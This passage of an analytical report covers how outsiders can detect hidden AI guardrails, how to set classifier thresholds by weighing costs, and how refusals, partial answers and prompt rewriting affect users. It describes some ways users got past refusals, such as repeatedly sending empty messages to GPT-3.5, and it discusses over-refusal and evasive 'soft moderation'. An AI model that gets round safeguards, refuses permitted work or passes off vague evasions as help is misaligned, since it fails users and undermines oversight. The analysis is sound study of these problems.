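Even a careful rewording may change how hard the task is, for example because the model knows more about weather simulations. Testers can check this by running both versions on a second model without the suspected guardrail. Suppose the first model repairs 50% of the weather versions and 42% of the training versions, while the second repairs 46% and 43%. The gap is eight points for the first model and three for the second, so the best estimate of the guardrail's effect is the difference, five points. This assumes that the rewording affects both models equally, which is more plausible if the models are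 closely related.

### How many runs a test needs

Models vary from run to run, so a handful of failures proves little. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the trigger, the number of runs needed for each version is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a drop from 50% to 45%,

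*n* = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560,

or about 1,600 with a small allowance for failed runs. The number falls quickly as the drop gets larger.

| Success rate with the trigger (50% without it) | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 49% | 39,200 |
| 45% | 1,560 |
| 40% | 385 |
| 30% | 90 |
| 20% | 36 |

Several things can increase the number of runs a test needs. If the detector catches only half of the runs that contain the trigger, a five-point drop shows up as 2.5 points, and the test needs about four times as many runs. Adding the second model doubles both the runs for each version and the number of groups, so testing for a five-point effect takes about 12,500 runs in total. A tester who tries 20 different triggers should expect one false alarm at the usual 5% level, and guarding against that takes about 3,000 runs per version for each trigger.

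Choosing tasks well can lower the number of runs needed. If the model almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others, comparing the versions task by task removes much of the noise. With half the tasks at a 90% success rate and half at 10%, detecting a five-point drop on each would take about 560 runs per version. But 1,600 runs of the same ten tasks would only show what happens on those ten, so a tester who wants to draw conclusions about AI research in general needs many different tasks.

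### Testing which model an interface serves

Grading each answer as a pass or a fail discards most of the information in it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares the text of the answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts many times to an interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

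The test measures whether answers resemble others from their own set more than they resemble answers from the other set. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the interface, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *k* is a score for how similar two texts are, the measure is

average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

The test statistic is close to zero if the two sources behave alike. The similarity score that worked well compares two answers position by position and counts the matches. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Of 31 commercial interfaces tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

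A difference of this kind could come from a software bug or a cheaper way of running the model. It doesn't show that the answers were worse or that anyone meant to deceive. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which the public doesn't have for Fable 5 or ChatGPT. Testers can instead send identical prompts on different dates, or from an ordinary account and a vetted one, and compare the answers. This can reveal a difference, but not which version is the full model.

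A provider can make a model change much harder to detect by substituting a different model for only some requests, or by recognising a test and serving the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai, Tianneng Shi, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, examined these tactics and found that detection methods based on text alone struggle with subtle or adaptive substitution. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many interfaces don't reveal them. The paper also considered secure hardware that can certify which model is running.

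Targeted guardrails are hard to find for a similar reason. If a safeguard alters 0.03% of traffic, a test with 10,000 typical prompts would include about three altered answers. That is too few for any statistical method to be of much use, so the tester has to guess what triggers the safeguard first and then write prompts that should set it off.

### What only an insider can check

With enough runs, an outsider can show that a service does worse on one version of a task than on another, but it is harder to show why. Goldman reports that early in 2026, Anthropic made unannounced changes to its Claude Code tool that developers said had made it worse. A user who measured a drop at the time could not have told whether an ordinary product change or a safety measure had caused it.

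An outsider cannot prove that a service has no hidden guardrail. Even if 1,600 runs of each version give identical success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The result also applies only to the subjects, accounts and dates tested. Asking the model doesn't help much, because it may have no information about any changes the service made to its prompt or weights.

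An auditor inside the company could settle most of this without thousands of runs. The auditor could list every intervention that can change an answer, including extra weights and steering vectors, and check the list against the software that handles live requests. Logs selected by the company would not be enough, since they might not record every intervention. The auditor could then draw a random sample of requests where an intervention was applied, have experts judge how many were legitimate, and rerun each one with the intervention switched off. Comparing the two answers would measure the loss directly, while a successful outside test can only estimate it for the tasks tested.

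An audit would also address part of Anthropic's case for secrecy. The auditor could publish the share of traffic affected, the share of altered requests that were legitimate, and any change in scope since the last audit, while keeping the triggers confidential. Attackers would learn little from those figures. Users would still not know whether a particular answer had been altered, but they could better judge how likely it was.

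## Putting a price on errors and setting the threshold

A company that knows how many legitimate requests its guardrail stops must still decide whether that number is acceptable. One way is to estimate the harm from wrongful stops and from missed harmful requests in the same unit, then choose the threshold that minimizes the total. The calculation is simple, but the estimates are hard to make, especially for the worst harms.

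### The threshold rule

Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, stopping a legitimate request costs *S*, and answering a harmful one (a miss) costs *M*. Stopping the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*, because it does damage only if the request was legitimate. Answering it has an expected cost of *pM*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, which means

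*p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*).

If a wrongful stop costs $2 and a miss costs $2,000, the service should stop any request whose chance of being harmful is above 2/2,002, or about 1 in 1,000. It should therefore stop a request that has a 99.8% chance of being innocent, because the remaining 0.2% is twice the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general and gives the example of a bank, which may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine. Doctors use a similar rule to decide when a disease is likely enough to treat. *The threshold model revisited* credits the model behind that rule to Pauker and Kassirer.

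Only the ratio of the two costs matters, as Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) explain in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. A company that can't put a dollar figure on either error can instead ask how many wrongful stops it would accept to prevent one miss. A guardrail's existing threshold also implies a ratio, even if nobody at the company chose one. In the same way, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats patients once their chance of disease reaches 5% is acting as if an untreated case were 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

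Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A company might count a stopped attack as a gain of $2,000 and an answered attack as a loss of $2,000. This counts the same $2,000 twice, which halves the threshold to about 1 in 2,000.

### From scores to probabilities

The rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Developers tend to train classifiers on data with a far higher share of harmful requests than live traffic has. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the classifier scores a request at 0.91. Elkan's correction for the change in base rate turns that score into a probability of about 1 in 1,000 on the invented service from the first section, where one request in 10,000 is harmful. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would therefore let through everything that scores below 0.91, even though it sounds extremely cautious. The correction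 assumes that nothing else about the requests has changed, so the company should check it against labelled live traffic.

Many developers choose thresholds without considering how much harm each kind of error does. *SEA-SafeguardBench* criticises the common practice of stopping anything that scores above 0.5, and found that two guardrail models balanced catches and false alarms best at a threshold of about 0.1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other methods, one of which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This method accepts any number of false alarms to avoid missing a single known example, so one oddly worded or mislabelled example could lower the threshold for everyone.

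The other method maximises Youden's J, which also implies a ratio of costs, although it looks neutral. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that it agrees with the cost rule when the cost-based threshold equals the base rate. On the invented service, maximising J therefore treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful stop. If one request in 100 were harmful, that ratio would fall to 99, even though the harm itself had not changed.

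### Average and marginal cost

The hypothetical service's filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of legitimate ones. At $2 per wrongful stop, these errors cost users about $100,000 a day, or $105 for each harmful request stopped. If each missed harmful request costs $2,000, the filter appears to be well worth its cost. Suppose the company could also choose a looser setting that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.05% of legitimate ones.

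| | Loose setting | Strict setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped per day | 900 | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests stopped per day | 5,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Cost of wrongful stops per day | $10,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost per harmful request stopped | $11 | $105 | $1,800 |

The company would stop 900 harmful requests a day under either setting. The strict setting stops 50 more and costs an extra $90,000 a day, or $1,800 for each additional request stopped. This marginal cost should guide the choice because it covers only what the choice changes. If a miss cost $1,000, the strict setting would cost $40,000 a day more than it saved, even though its average cost is only $105 per harmful request stopped.

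The best-known example of this mistake comes from medicine. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) describes a study of a cheap test for colon cancer that the American Cancer Society once recommended doing six times. Among 10,000 people, six rounds cost an average of $2,441 per cancer found. But the first five find almost every cancer, so the sixth costs about $47 million for each additional one. After the study appeared, the society recommended fewer tests.

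Even the $1,800 is an average over the last 50 catches. Suppose a middle setting catches 93% and wrongly stops 0.2%. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one costs $1,000 per additional catch, and moving from the middle to the strict one costs $3,000. If a miss costs $2,000, the middle setting is the best of the three, but a company that compared only the loose and strict settings would not find it. A company should plot costs for many thresholds before choosing one.

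### When a blocked attacker can go elsewhere

These figures assume that blocked attackers give up. If 80% of them get equal help from another tool, the strict setting prevents harm from only 190 of the 950 requests it stops, and the average cost rises from $105 to $526. The marginal cost rises to $9,000, because only ten of the last 50 catches prevent harm. If a miss costs $2,000, the strict setting is no longer worthwhile.

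Legitimate users can switch tools too. If they can find an equally good answer elsewhere in two minutes, they lose only two minutes to the guardrail. A company that accounts for switching when it estimates a guardrail's benefit should also account for it when it estimates the cost.

Displacement also creates a collective problem. If every company reasons that attackers could go to a competitor, all of them may loosen their guardrails, and attackers could then use any company's model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying that their protections depend partly on what other developers do. The 80% figure is reasonable for one company acting alone, but a regulator setting a rule for all companies should use a lower one.

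### Estimating the cost of a wrongful stop

The user's time is the easiest part to price. Under the US government's standard values (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*), unpaid time is worth $20.27 an hour, so $2 buys about six minutes. For paid work, the guidance doubles the hourly wage to cover benefits and overheads, so $2 buys about two and a half minutes at the median wage and 48 seconds for a typical lawyer.

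Lost work is harder to price because a few stops can account for most of the damage. Suppose 98 of every 100 wrongful stops cost $2 each, and the other two each ruin an eight-hour day of paid work, worth about $390 at the median wage. The average cost is then nearly $10, and the strict setting's last 50 catches cost about $8,800 each. A company that measured only the typical stop would miss this, so it should ask affected users what happened next, using a random sample large enough to include the rare bad cases.

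Economists can also estimate what access is worth to people. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that users would need $124.50 on average, but the median user only about $11. At 300 requests a month, that is 42 cents per request on average and 4 cents for the median user.

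Those amounts are well below $2, but they are averages over every request, including trivial ones. The value also varies widely among users, and 12% refused even $500. In *What is generative AI worth?*, an update of the same research, Nguyen concludes from the gap between mean and median that a small number of users get far more value than the rest. If those users include the biologists and security professionals whom guardrails stop most often, an average over all users will understate the loss. A company could run a similar experiment on requests in its safety margin, offering users a credit of random size to accept a weaker answer and recording how many prefer the full one.

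### Estimating the cost of a miss

A harmful request does not cause harm every time a service answers it, and some of the harm would have happened anyway. The cost of a miss is therefore

*M* = (chance of a successful attack with the answer − chance without it) × damage.

If an answer raises the chance of a million-dollar theft from 1% to 1.2%, the miss costs $2,000. A company that forgot to subtract the 1% would calculate $12,000 and set its threshold six times too low. The 1% chance of theft without the answer should include whatever help the attacker could get from other tools. This already accounts for displacement, so the company should not subtract it again.

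The difference can be small. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify security flaws that weaker models could also identify. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, a miss of this kind does almost no extra harm, so the rule gives little reason to accept the additional false positives from the classifier that Anthropic added. But the test may understate what Fable 5 contributes, because reproducing a known result can be easier than finding it first.

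Anthropic may have had a good reason to add the classifier anyway. After learning of the bypass, the US government had placed export controls on the model, which led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. If the new classifier helped end the suspension, its benefit to users was much larger than the harm it prevented. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass partly by its "capability gain", meaning how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow.

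In biology, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else, so failing to block such a user could do very great harm. Such a gain in capability is hard to measure because no one can ethically test whether an attack would work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist expertise wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts judged the plans. Such a study can show whether a model helps people plan, but a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

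### Objections to pricing

The most serious objection is that a catastrophe can outweigh every other cost in the calculation. Kearsley's central value for preventing one death is $14.1 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $14.1 trillion. If answering one harmful request raised the chance of such a pandemic by one in a million, the miss would cost $14.1 million, and the threshold would be about 1 in 7 million. One request in 10,000 on the invented service is harmful, so if every harmful request carried this risk, the company would have to block nearly every request.

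Most harmful requests concern fraud, harassment or other crimes that could not start a pandemic. A company can therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, so that the very low one applies only to the chance that a request would help with a pandemic weapon. For a question about a spreadsheet, that chance is far below 1 in 7 million. Each threshold also depends on the cost of wrongly stopping a request, which can vary too.

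| Cost of a miss | Threshold if a wrongful stop costs $2 | Threshold if a wrongful stop costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| $200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $14.1 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 70,000 |

Banks can put a price on errors in card payments, since a wrongly approved payment costs them its full amount. Using Elkan's illustrative costs, a bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. Anthropic already separates some security requests by severity, allowing searches for vulnerabilities but not exploit development. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this is part of the reason the model's security safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before.

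Even with separate thresholds, nobody knows the tiny probabilities. The one-in-a-million figure above is invented. If the true figure were one in a billion, the miss would cost $14,100 and the threshold would be about 1 in 7,000. Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence on biological attacks too limited to estimate expected harm.

A company can often choose a setting without knowing exactly what a miss costs, because it only needs to know whether that cost is above or below the marginal cost of preventing one. With 80% displacement, that marginal cost was $9,000. If estimates for the cost of a miss range from $20,000 to $20 million, the strict setting is better than the loose one across the whole range. If they range from $200 to $200,000, the better setting depends on where the true cost falls, and the company should try to narrow the range before relying on the calculation.

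Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to cyberattacks. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm, scaled from a worldwide baseline of between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The added harm exceeds their $1 billion reference point across that range. If access were limited to vetted users, it is much less certain whether the harm would exceed $1 billion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, so the real uncertainty is wider than this range. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of defenders' use of AI, so it can't by itself justify blocking defenders.

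Pricing can also hide who bears each loss. At $2 each, about 7 million wrongful stops cost as much as one death, and the strict setting produces that many every five months. Some people would deny that any number of six-minute delays could outweigh a death. Defenders of pricing can reply that the $14.1 million is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives, and that people accept slightly higher risks to save time by driving faster. But drivers benefit from the time they save, while the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the AI service that helped the attacker.

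A company should not count only losses to itself and its customers. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, leaves out effects on anyone other than the user. The cost of a miss should include victims' losses, and the cost of a wrongful stop should include losses to patients who wait longer for a drug. Someone outside the product team should also choose the ratio between the costs of the two errors. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies defences against planted documents that mislead AI systems, treats the ratio as a decision for whoever governs the system and tests values from 1 to 20.

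Some losses are hard to express in money, such as the humiliation of someone who asks for help after an assault and gets a refusal. Elkan's rule also works with other units, such as time or the severity of an illness, and Anterola and colleagues propose counting biological harm in casualties. A company can also limit the burden directly. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) requires safeguards for biology assistants to deny no more than 20% of harmless requests, after allowing for sampling error. Two configurations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but still failed, because their true denial rates for harmless requests could have been as high as 51.8% and 40.9%.

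For a few categories, such as instructions for making a pandemic pathogen, a company may reasonably decide that no benefit to legitimate users justifies allowing a request. That rule settles what to do when a request certainly belongs to the category, but the company still needs a threshold for uncertain cases. If it blocked every request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging, it would block most virology requests. One option is to set the largest share of prohibited requests it will tolerate missing in that category, then choose the classifier that meets that limit while blocking the fewest legitimate requests.

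## Refusing, answering in part or rewriting

A threshold determines which requests a service treats as doubtful, but the service still has to decide how to respond. Within the same conversation, it can refuse, answer in part or rewrite the request. The choice affects how much help an honest user loses, how much someone misusing the service still gets, and whether anyone notices a mistake.

### Refusal

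An honest user can recognise a refusal within seconds and then complain, reword the request or try another tool. But if the refusal was a mistake, the user has lost the whole answer.

A refusal gives a misuser nothing except a clue about what the service blocks. But if the refusal comes from the model rather than a classifier, the misuser may get an answer by trying again, because models generate text partly at random. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, while an honest person who accepts the first refusal gets none.

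*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studied public chat logs and found one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users who often replied to a refusal with an empty message. This made the model respond again, and it frequently supplied what it had just refused. Empty messages made up 41% of this group's replies to refusals, and 78% of the other replies repeated or escalated the request. Empty replies were much rarer with every other model.

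Kireyev used the same randomness to estimate whether refusals drive people away, comparing conversations in which a model refused a prompt with ones in which it answered a nearly identical prompt, and adjusting for the remaining differences. In one pair, two people sent the model Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent gangster speech. It refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and chat log. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

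Without the adjustment, some losses look much larger. The raw gap for the model Koala-13b was 21 points and the adjusted gap was 3, because people who send risky prompts are more likely to stop writing, however the model replies. The method is useful for companies that can't randomise refusals. But another message is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, since users may leave because the answer was complete or stay to argue with a refusal.

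### What votes against refusals show

Votes measure people's preferences more directly. On the website Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, identifying refusals with a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses.

| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
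|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

People clearly prefer an answer, even one with a disclaimer. The votes don't show that the refusals were mistakes, because someone who wanted help with a crime could also vote against a refusal. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as potentially harmful. Refusals won 11% of the votes on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. Voters may be slightly more forgiving when the reason for a refusal is obvious, but the rival model may also have refused more of the flagged prompts, making it easier to beat.

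The wording of a refusal also matters. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. Longer refusals often include reasons or alternatives, but we can't tell from length alone which of these people valued.

What users prefer is also a poor guide to what benefits them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate responses from an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. The refusals either gave no reason or said that information was missing or conflicting, and none cited safety. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. A company that chose its guardrails by user satisfaction could therefore favor answers that are worse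 than no answer.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that language models used as judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than people do. To find out what a user lost, evaluators have to check what the response contained.

### How safe completion works

Partial answers are meant to reduce what legitimate users lose when a model refuses. Starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI trained models to give partial answers using a method it calls safe completion. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how the new method evaluates the answer instead.

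The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full, answers requests on restricted subjects with general guidance but no operational detail, and refuses when it can't safely help even in part. A refusal should include a short reason and some alternatives.

The model then practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each answer,

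*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it complies with OpenAI's policy for the subject. Both range from 0 to 1. For requests about crime, the policy asks whether the answer would make harm materially easier. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing the task or by offering something else that serves the user's goal. Some invented scores show what the formula encourages.

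| Answer to a dual-use request | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The formula gives a partial answer a much higher reward than a refusal, but it doesn't set an absolute limit on harm. In the last row, the model gets a little more reward for including a detail that slightly violates the policy. How often this happens in training depends on how much the safety score falls for minor violations.

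The request still matters to some extent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, then under OpenAI's policy the model should refuse to provide even general information that it would give to someone else.

### Did honest users gain?

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, though these two models differed in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

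GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A misuser who gets past this kind of training is therefore likely to get less dangerous help.

Human reviewers found the partial answers more useful. In a comparison of the two smaller models on 2,000 prompts, reviewers judged the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

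These figures may overstate the gain for honest users. On OpenAI's automated four-point scale of helpfulness, the smaller model improved by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so a model can improve its score without doing any of what the user asked.

The scale also covers only the answers that OpenAI's grader judged safe. Suppose 100 honest people ask the same dual-use question. A refusal-trained model gives 80 of them a full answer, which scores 4 but breaks the policy, and refuses the other 20. Its published helpfulness would be 1, because only the refusals, which score 1, count. If a safe-completion model gives all 100 people a partial answer that scores 3, the average for these users falls from 3.4 to 3, even though published helpfulness rises from 1 to 3. The lower average may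 be justified by the gain in safety, but an evaluator who wants to measure the effect on users has to include the full answers they used to get.

Later evidence suggests that safe completion has not solved over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues designed their health benchmark to measure safe completion as well as refusals, and found that large frontier models, including GPT-5, tended to over-refuse more than smaller ones. OpenAI has also kept adding blocks. It reported in 2026 that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol stop roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they can hinder benign users.

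Other researchers have tried to improve the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This could make a correct refusal more useful and a mistaken one less frustrating, but the user still wouldn't get the answer.

### Why people like partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on partial answers. Its 480 participants, all in the United States, gave eight ratings each, for a total of 3,840. Participants read a question and a motive to adopt. For example, the question might be how to make fire without matches, and the motive either to learn camping skills or to destroy evidence. They then rated a prepared response on several seven-point scales.

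Some participants saw full answers to the benign requests and some form of refusal to the malicious ones, and the others saw the reverse. The table shows how far the average ratings for three types of response fell below those for a full answer.

| Response | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | How far the chatbot seemed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | −4.18 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.08 | −1.45 | −3.39 |
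| Partial answer | −1.42 | −0.62 | −1.34 |

Partial answers lowered ratings less than half as much as bare refusals did on every scale shown. The motive assigned to participants made almost no difference to most ratings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals rather than on detecting intent, although they also found that detecting intent accurately adds value.

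The last column suggests a less flattering reason for the result. The researchers define a partial answer as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no explicit refusal. Participants thought these answers complied almost as well as full ones, so some may not have noticed what was missing. They were also playing a role and never had to use the answers, so vagueness caused them little trouble.

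A better test would give people a real task and one of the three responses, then measure how many finish and how long they take. Partial answers might still do best, but anyone who spent ten minutes trying to follow one before giving up would have been better off with a refusal.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely gave partial answers of this kind, and that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked them last. The researchers see this as a conflict with what users want, but the low rankings could also be a sensible penalty for evasiveness.

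### Vague answers that look like help

A good partial answer makes clear what it leaves out. In the software maintainer example, the model would explain the flaw, show how to repair it and state that it won't write the demonstration. A bad partial answer would offer several paragraphs on the importance of secure coding. Neither gives an attacker the exploit, but the bad answer wastes the maintainer's time and may leave the flaw in place. The maintainer might also assume that the model wasn't able to do more, and so never report that it withheld help by mistake. The hedged answers that Weidener and colleagues counted in their biology test could be either kind.

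Vague answers are hard to count. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) collected more than 700,000 responses from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive prompts in 13 languages. It distinguished complete refusals from "soft moderation", which includes partial answers, changes of subject, ethical lectures and false statements. Existing classifiers missed too much soft moderation, so the researchers trained their own.

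Soft moderation appeared in 14.3% of responses in German contexts and 24.9% in Zulu contexts. Models may restrict their answers more in Zulu, or they may be less capable in the language and give worse answers. Restricted responses were on average about half as long as the others, but that average includes outright refusals, so a short length would not help a tester find the padded answers.

Training against over-refusal can make the problem worse if it rewards a model just for not refusing. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, one grader checks only whether the response directly refuses, so an evasive answer would pass. The method therefore averages that grader's score with the score from a second model that rewards helpful answers.

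*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* recommends that evaluators write down, before a test, what help a safe answer to each request should still contain. They then give each answer one score for how much of that help it provides and another for how much dangerous detail it reveals. This catches vague answers, which would reveal nothing dangerous but score close to zero for help.

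### Rewritten prompts in image services

A service can also rewrite the user's prompt instead of limiting the answer. Image generators often do this to improve quality. A short prompt such as "a dog on a beach" leaves most of the picture open, so a language model adds details about the light, setting and style.

The same step can enforce a policy. According to OpenAI's 2023 system card for its image generator DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures, specify people's attributes and turn branded objects into generic ones. A cartoonist who asked for a particular president might therefore get an anonymous man in a suit. Developers who used the API couldn't switch the rewriting off, but they could see the new text in a field called "revised_prompt".

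Adjustments of this kind went badly wrong in Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers got Black and Asian people in uniform, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar errors. Within days of the complaints, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

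Raghavan didn't say whether Gemini had rewritten users' prompts, though some outside researchers suspected that it had added terms for ethnic diversity. Google was trying to correct a real bias, since image generators tend to show a narrow range of people when a prompt doesn't specify whom to show. Users noticed the errors because the pictures were absurd. Far fewer would have noticed if the system had changed the people in an ordinary street scene against the user's wishes.

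Rewriting prompts was still normal practice in 2025. OpenAI's image tool for developers revised prompts automatically and returned the revised text, while Google let developers turn off the prompt enhancer in its Imagen models. Companies have since released newer systems, including ChatGPT Images 2.6, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists, so testers should check whether the current version of a service rewrites prompts and, if so, returns the new text.

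A rewrite stops a misuser only if it removes everything that makes the request harmful. Someone who wants a fake picture of a politician can describe the politician's face, hair and usual clothes without using the name. The cartoonist could do the same, but only after realising that the service had removed the name.

### Redaction and softened wording

Services can also rewrite text. The most common form is redaction, in which a program replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before the model reads them. This protects the people mentioned in a document and makes little difference to a user who wants, say, a summary of a complaint.

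The loss is larger when the task depends on the missing detail. Suppose a lawyer asks about a will that leaves a house to one sister and a debt to another. If both names become "[NAME]", the prompt no longer shows who gets what. Numbered placeholders would keep the sisters distinct, and the service could put the real names back into the answer. A doctor checking a child's dose needs the patient's age but not the date of birth, so replacing the date with the age would protect privacy without making the answer worse.

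Redaction does little to prevent misuse that doesn't depend on the redacted details. A blackmailer, for example, can get a threatening letter addressed to "[NAME]" and fill in the name afterwards. Redaction works better against someone who wants the model to find or compile a stranger's personal details, because it removes the information they want.

Softened wording is harder to spot than a placeholder, which shows where the service has removed something. If someone asks an AI service to correct the grammar in a police statement, it might change "he said he would kill me" to "he made me feel unsafe". The new sentence reads well but leaves out the most important evidence. A translator using the service could lose an insult or a threat in the same way. Users would have to compare the two versions to notice, so the service should mark every change.

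### Approval, disclosure and secrecy

The harm from a mistaken rewrite depends on when the user discovers it. If the service shows the new version for approval, the user can correct it before anything else happens. But approval takes time, and it works badly for automated jobs because there may be nobody to respond.

Asking users to approve each rewrite is often worth the time. If checking a rewrite takes five seconds and discovering a bad one afterwards wastes two minutes, approval saves time whenever more than about 4% of rewrites are bad (5/120). The break-even point is lower if the user might otherwise rely on a bad result without noticing.

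Disclosing the rewrite afterwards avoids the delay, but it helps only if the person who made the request sees the disclosure. When an API returns a revised prompt to a developer, the developer's customers won't see it unless the app displays it.

A hidden rewrite leaves users in the same doubt as the safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5 did. It also may not fool attackers, because someone who asked for a named politician and got a stranger can guess what happened. A service can instead tell users that it changed their request, and roughly how, without publishing the rule it applied.

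### Scoring the departure from the request

Refusal counts miss rewrites entirely, since the user always receives something. Evaluators can instead measure how far the result departs from what the user asked for. Before looking at any results, they list the requirements in the original request and give each a weight for its importance. They then mark each requirement 1 if the result meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. If *wᵢ* is the weight of a requirement and *mᵢ* its mark, then

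departure = 1 − (sum of *wᵢmᵢ*) / (sum of *wᵢ*).

A score of 0 means the user got everything they asked for, and 1 means they got none of it. The list should include a requirement that the result add nothing the user would object to.

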